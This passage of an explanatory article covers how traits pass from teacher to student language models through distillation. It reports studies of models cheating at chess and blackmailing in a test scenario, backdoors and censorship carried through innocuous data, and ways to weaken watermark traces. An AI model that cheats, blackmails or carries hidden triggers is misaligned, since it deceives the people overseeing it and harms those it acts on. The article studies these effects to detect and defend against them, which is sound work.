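2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might write 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436.
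3. Software discards any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. A student that starts from the same base model trains on the remaining lists. It never sees the instruction about owls.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal, but the result depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues used one Qwen model as both teacher and student, and trained the student on 25,800 lists from the teacher, which had a preference for cats. After full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters, the student named cats 3 per cent of the time. With the smallest version of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on, it named them 87 per cent of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

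An earlier paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues attribute the first finding to using the same learning rate for every size of add-on, and their result with 500,000 lists contradicts the second.

Nief and colleagues also found that one student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when that prompt was present, but in only 12.9 per cent without it. The untrained model's rate was 8.9 per cent. A developer who tests a student under one system prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

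A love of cats is harmless, but Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, transferred more complex traits between copies of the same model:

| Teacher's trait | What the student trained on | Student's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters accurately | Answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | Number lists | French in 23.5% of such cases | 0% with men's names |
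| Cheating at a computer chess game | Number lists | Cheated in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

The French rule is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The student learned both the behaviour and its trigger from data that contained no names and no French.

For the French and chess results, the students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. The backdoor also passed through ordinary text, but this took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the French rate peaked at 17 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues describe their tasks as somewhat artificial and don't claim to know how often such transfer happens in commercial training.

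### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the parameters that teacher and student share at the start. In a simplified version of the argument, both models start from the same parameters, and further training then changes the teacher's by a small amount $\Delta$. For a given prompt, this changes the teacher's outputs by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters change by

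$$\delta = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta^{\top}\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2} \ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Because $\Delta^{\top}\delta$ can't be negative, the step never takes the student away from the teacher's parameters, and it usually takes the student closer. This holds whatever the prompt is about, including numbers. A student with a different starting point has a different $J$, so learning to match the teacher's numbers need not change its opinion of cats.

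In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether a shared starting model is necessary. They trained thousands of small students on number lists and compared each with control students whose teacher had no preference. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the teacher's preferred animal, and the median gain among those students.

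| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| A Pythia and an OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can occur without a shared starting model, but it is usually far weaker. Exceptions included one student with different initial parameters and text order that gained 61.1 points. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

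Other teams found no transfer between model families. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron student on the letter-counting Qwen model's answers. The student scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for a control, although training Nemotron directly on letter counting raised its score to 80.9 per cent.

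An open-weight teacher from the student's own family often produces better scores, but these results complicate the advice to choose one. The risk of subliminal transfer is highest when the teacher and student share exactly the same base model, such as when Qwen 3 8B teaches a student that starts from the Qwen 3 8B base. A larger Qwen model has different parameters, so it may keep some of the family advantage with less risk. A closed teacher carries little of this risk unless the student is trained inside the provider's own service, because outsiders can't download the teacher's base model.

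Changing the base model gives less protection if the student learns from the teacher's token probabilities. Tang and colleagues also used on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student writes. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in a smaller set of comparisons, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. The text did not mention bears, but the teacher gave words such as "bear" a slightly higher probability. When the researchers excluded animal names from the calculation, almost none of the preference passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. Developers using this method therefore have to consider the probabilities as well as the text.

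The university group also can't control how other people use its dataset. It could train one student, find nothing wrong and publish the data, and someone using a different base model or training method could still get a different result. If the documentation names the exact teacher, others can at least avoid using the same base model.

Testing for an inherited trait usually requires knowing what to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, describe a method that avoids this requirement when the student shares its teacher's base model. They compare how training on several datasets from one teacher changes the student's parameters. The datasets teach different skills, but a hidden trait shifts the parameters in the same direction each time. The researchers used this common direction to identify the animal preferences without being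 told what they were, and then to suppress them with almost no effect on the student's other work.

### Censorship and other traits that cross families

Ordinary text carries far more information than lists of numbers, and it can pass traits between unrelated models. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) tested this with political censorship. The teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44 per cent of the documented facts in a set of questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs. The student, a small Llama base model, denied about 1 per cent before training.

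Conmy had Qwen answer 20,000 general prompts and removed the four examples that another model flagged as sensitive in China. After training on the rest, the student still denied about 35 per cent of the facts.

Conmy then added 660 prompts about China to the training data. With Qwen's answers, the student's rate rose to 48 per cent. With answers from Google's Gemma 3, which were more honest on these subjects, it fell to about 5 per cent, so adding good examples worked after deleting bad ones had failed.

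This is one experiment with a 3-billion-parameter student, and it isn't yet clear how the censorship got through. Conmy notes that early follow-up work points to more general political content in the training data. That would fit earlier research on teachers that answered ordinary instructions while favouring a country or a religion. As Feng and colleagues explain, that preference survived filtering and passed between model families, but later investigators found that it left subtle traces, which people and models could often identify. Filtering out mentions of Tiananmen won't remove a general tendency to defer to governments.

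The result also doesn't show that every American model with Chinese teachers is censored. Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, learned from many teachers and far more data. But a developer who uses a Chinese teacher for general conversation has good reason to test for censorship in more than one language. Conmy found that the Chinese model MiniMax M3 was surprisingly honest in English but much more censored when he translated the questions into Mandarin. The student's base model needs the same test. Conmy chose Llama partly because the Qwen base model showed considerable censorship before any distillation.

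The content of a teacher's data depends on the prompts the student's developer chooses, as well as on where the teacher comes from. DeepSeek, for example, allegedly asked Claude for inoffensive answers to political questions.

Conmy also studied blackmail, using a test in which a model finds evidence of an affair in a company's emails and could use it as leverage. Gemma 4 31B blackmailed someone in nearly every run. A Nemotron student trained on Gemma's general answers did so in 26 per cent of runs, up from about 5 per cent. Deleting the 844 role-play examples made no difference, but replacing Gemma's answers to them with those of a better-behaved Qwen model cut the rate to 8.7 per cent. A student built on a Qwen base model rarely resorted to blackmail, so a trait that passes to one student may not pass to another.

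### Whether distilled models lose safeguards

Anthropic and US officials have warned that distillation spreads dangerous abilities without the accompanying safeguards. In its February announcement, Anthropic said illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain those safeguards", but it gave no measurements. The claim is easier to assess for some safeguards than for others.

Many of a closed provider's safeguards are outside the model. The provider can check who opens an account, use separate software to screen requests and answers, and ban customers who ask for help with a weapon. None of these safeguards are in the text that a student trains on, so the student's developer has to build its own. Anthropic's claim is right about these safeguards, but it applies equally to any open-weight model that people run on their own computers, whether or not its developer used distillation.

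Refusals are different because the provider trains them into the model, and they appear in its text. Whether a student learns them depends on what the developer collects and keeps. If a developer asks a closed model for 100,000 programs, the model might refuse 300 of the requests because they are for malicious software. A filter that runs each program and discards those that fail would remove all 300 refusals, because they contain no code, so the student would not be trained on any refusals. A developer who collects general conversations and keeps the refusals could get a student that declines many of the same requests as its teacher, including harmless ones.

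There is little public evidence on which outcome is more common. Gudibande and colleagues' 2023 study found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers wrote less toxic text than before, which suggests that some of a closed teacher's caution can pass to its students. But a model that avoids offensive language could still help with a cyberattack. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) points out that a student can match its teacher's predictions without acquiring all of its behaviour, and that distillation can change a model's social biases in ways that ordinary tests don't reveal. This is a good reason to test refusals separately, but it doesn't show that distillation removes them.

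Sokhansanj treats it as an open question whether distillation "transfers or strips away safeguards", and suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, study it. Anthropic's claim about trained refusals is plausible but unproven without published figures on how often distilled models and their teachers refuse requests or comply with harmful ones.

A useful study would give the same harmful and harmless requests to the teacher, to the student before and after distillation, and to a second student trained on another teacher's answers to the same prompts. The student's score before distillation is essential for judging whether distillation made it safer. In an invented example, a teacher complies with 2 per cent of harmful requests, and its student's rate falls from 60 per cent to 40 per cent during distillation. The student is still much less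 cautious than its teacher, as Anthropic would predict, but safer than before. The second student would show how much of the change came from this particular teacher and how much from training on any assistant's answers.

### Identifying a student's teacher

An investigator might try to identify a student's teacher from what the student has inherited. The simplest method is to ask the student what model it is, but the answer is weak evidence. A student that says it is Claude, for example, can have picked up the name from the web instead of from Claude's outputs.

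This evidence is weaker the more often models with other teachers make the same claim. Suppose 60 per cent of models distilled from Claude sometimes call themselves Claude, compared with 20 per cent of other models. An investigator who initially sees an even chance that a model was distilled from Claude should raise that estimate to 75 per cent if the model calls itself Claude. If Claude's text spreads further and the share of other models that use the name rises to 50 per cent, the estimate should rise only to about 55 per cent.

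A developer can also easily remove the teacher's name. In another experiment, Conmy trained a Qwen student on answers from Gemma 3, which tends to express distress when users keep telling it that it is wrong. He then deleted every answer containing words such as "Google" or "Gemma" and trained the student again. The new student no longer identified itself as Gemma but expressed just as much distress. A model that never names its teacher may therefore still have inherited a great deal from that teacher.

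#### Habits of writing and working

A teacher's grammatical patterns are harder to remove than its name. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) describes a test based on sequences of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by two nouns, that distinguish each possible teacher from the others. In experiments with known teachers, students tended to reproduce their own teacher's patterns in both mathematics and conversation. The test worked reliably with about ten patterns per teacher, but longer lists began to include patterns that many models share.

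The test ranks a list of candidate teachers, so one will come first even if the real teacher isn't on the list. It also may not reliably distinguish a closed model from an open-weight model distilled from it, a serious limitation when so many models have been trained on one another's outputs.

Agents also have recognisable working habits. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open-weight coding model trained on Claude's runs. The student used the teacher's full range of actions but varied them less. The comparison shows that students inherit such habits, but because the teacher was already known, it doesn't show that an investigator could use them to identify an unknown one.

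#### How a watermark survives training

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to its model's text. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves before each new token, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce.

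A student that trains on this text learns which tokens tend to follow which, and so learns a faint version of the pattern. To look for it, an investigator collects $n$ tokens of the student's own writing, counts the $G$ green ones and calculates

$$z = \frac{G - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}.$$

In text with no watermark, $z$ is normally between −2 and 2. If 70 per cent of the teacher's tokens are green but only 51 per cent of the student's are, the investigator would expect 510 green tokens in 1,000 of the student's, and $z$ would be about 0.6, which could easily be chance. In 100,000 tokens, the same share would give a $z$ of about 6.3, which chance would almost never produce. The investigator must count a repeated phrase only once, since repeats aren't independent evidence.

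The student can learn the pattern only if the same few tokens always lead to the same division. A provider that changes its key often, or bases the division on a long stretch of text, leaves the student much less to learn. The developer can also weaken the trace by having another model rewrite the answers or by mixing in other data. Watermarks suit closed models best because the provider controls how the software picks each token, while someone who runs an open-weight model can turn the watermarking off.

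Dataset owners can also plant a signal. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) altered training text so that a model would learn to give a secret reply to a secret prompt, although the text contained neither.

A strong watermark trace would be much better evidence than a model's name, but it would show only that the teacher's text reached the student. The developer could have obtained that text through fraudulent accounts, from a public dataset or from web pages. A large amount of watermarked text would make an accidental source less likely. An investigator would still need account records like those behind Anthropic's accusations to prove fraud.

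#### Bessent's remark about watermarks

In a July interview reported by MeriTalk, Bessent spoke of finding American watermarks on Chinese models but didn't say which models, whose watermarks or what test had found them. According to Reuters' *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*, he added that officials would be "looking at that in the coming days or week", which suggests that their inquiry was still at an early stage.

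The remark describes strong evidence only if he meant hidden patterns of this kind, not a model's style or the name it gives itself. Two days after the interview, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers were pointing to the lack of evidence for the distillation claims.

The government could settle the matter without publishing the secret key. A provider could give the key to an independent laboratory, which would test the accused models alongside models released before the watermark was introduced. The older models should show no trace of the watermark, so the laboratory could use them to measure how often the test gives a false alarm. Many of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so the laboratory could generate as much text as it needed and read the token probabilities directly. Until someone publishes the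 results of such a test, Bessent's remark adds little to the case that Chinese companies distilled American models.
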